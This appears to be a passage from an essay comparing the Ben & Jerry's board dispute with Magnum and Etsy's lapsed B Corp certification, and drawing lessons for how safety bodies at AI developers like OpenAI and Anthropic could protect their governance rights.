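The term limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission whom the independent directors had nominated.

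Magnum argues that it amended the bylaws lawfully and that the directors had accepted earlier changes in 2022. In *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Marrow quotes the company as calling the new rules "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The directors answer that the agreement forbids removing them without a majority request, and that declaring them ineligible has the same effect. They also point out that most of them had served for less than nine years.

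The directors seem to have the better argument about the clause's purpose, because a promise not to remove directors gives little protection if the owner can invent a rule that disqualifies all of them. But the clause, as quoted in the lawsuit, doesn't mention new eligibility rules, so Magnum could argue that it didn't forbid them. An AI developer that gives a safety body the right to appoint directors could avoid this ambiguity by requiring the body's consent to any new qualification, term limit or code of conduct for those directors.

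### What the court has decided so far

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, had the right to sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He allowed claims about payments and board governance to continue, mainly against Magnum. He has not decided whether Magnum was entitled to remove the directors.

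The ruling means that the directors had much less power to enforce the agreement than people believed in 2000. They were responsible for the mission, but only the company could sue over many of their complaints, and the party they wanted to sue owned the company. The ruling does not mean that Unilever never censored the board.

Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation entirely. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate*). The new directors have worked on environmental justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They look well qualified,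 so the dispute is mostly about who chose them.

In September Magnum filed claims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour, of appointing friends to the board and of directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* reports that her lawyers called the claims intimidation and said Unilever's own executives had earlier dismissed the allegations as slander. The court has not ruled on the claims. When a board chooses its own members, an owner who wants to replace it can accuse it of favouring friends, whether or not that is true.

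Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. A spokesperson told Food Processing that the company had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and launched a flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen thinks the company now avoids the criticism that matters most. A good test would be a case where the new directors want to take a position that Magnum's investors dislike, but no such case is public yet.

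In October, Ben & Jerry's founders were exploring a deal that would separate the brand and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that the brand "is not for sale", according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

### Etsy's lapsed certification

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up its formal commitment much sooner and without a lawsuit. It had been a certified B Corp since 2012. B Corp certification is a private label for socially responsible companies, separate from the legal status of a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that awards the label required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation by the end of 2017 to stay certified.

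Etsy listed on the stock market in 2015. Its growth disappointed investors, and an activist fund pressed for changes. In May 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, and the company soon cut more than a fifth of its staff. That November Etsy announced that it would let its B Corp certification lapse. Keeping it would have required a shareholder vote to convert to a public benefit corporation, and nobody had much reason to push for one.

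Etsy's certification lasted about two and a half years after the company's listing, while the independent board at Ben & Jerry's lasted 25 years under an owner that often disliked it. The comparison is rough, since a certification gives nobody a vote. Still, the certification ended unless Etsy took a further step, whereas the board continued until someone acted against it. A safety right that needs regular renewal has the same weakness as Etsy's certification.

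### How AI developers differ

Foundation-owned companies often grow slowly by reinvesting their own profits. A leading AI developer can't do that yet, because it needs huge amounts of computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it. The Danish survival figures are therefore probably too optimistic for OpenAI, even without the selection problem. The start-up figures may be too pessimistic for Anthropic, because the founders' special share protects their control no matter how much stock the company sells.

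Staff matter more at AI developers than at any of the companies in these studies. Workers at an ice cream factory can strike, but they can't take the business to a competitor over a weekend, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. A safety-minded director therefore needs the staff's support in a way that Mittal did not need the factory workers'.

Outsiders also have far more at stake in an AI developer's decisions. If a court finds that Magnum broke the agreement, it can order payments or reinstate directors, and the damage will mostly be to a brand and the causes it supported. Two years after the directors filed their second lawsuit, the central question about their seats is still undecided. A court that took as long over an AI release would rule after the developer had replaced the model, and might be unable to undo any harm it had caused.

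The high stakes could make it easier for a safety body to get an urgent court order. In 2022, the judge in the Ben & Jerry's case refused to act quickly because he saw no irreparable harm in a sale of ice cream rights. A body with test results showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would have a much stronger case, provided that it had the right to sue in its own name. Anthropic's Trust is better placed to sue than the directors of Ben & Jerry's were, because as a shareholder it can go to court itself over a disputed board seat.
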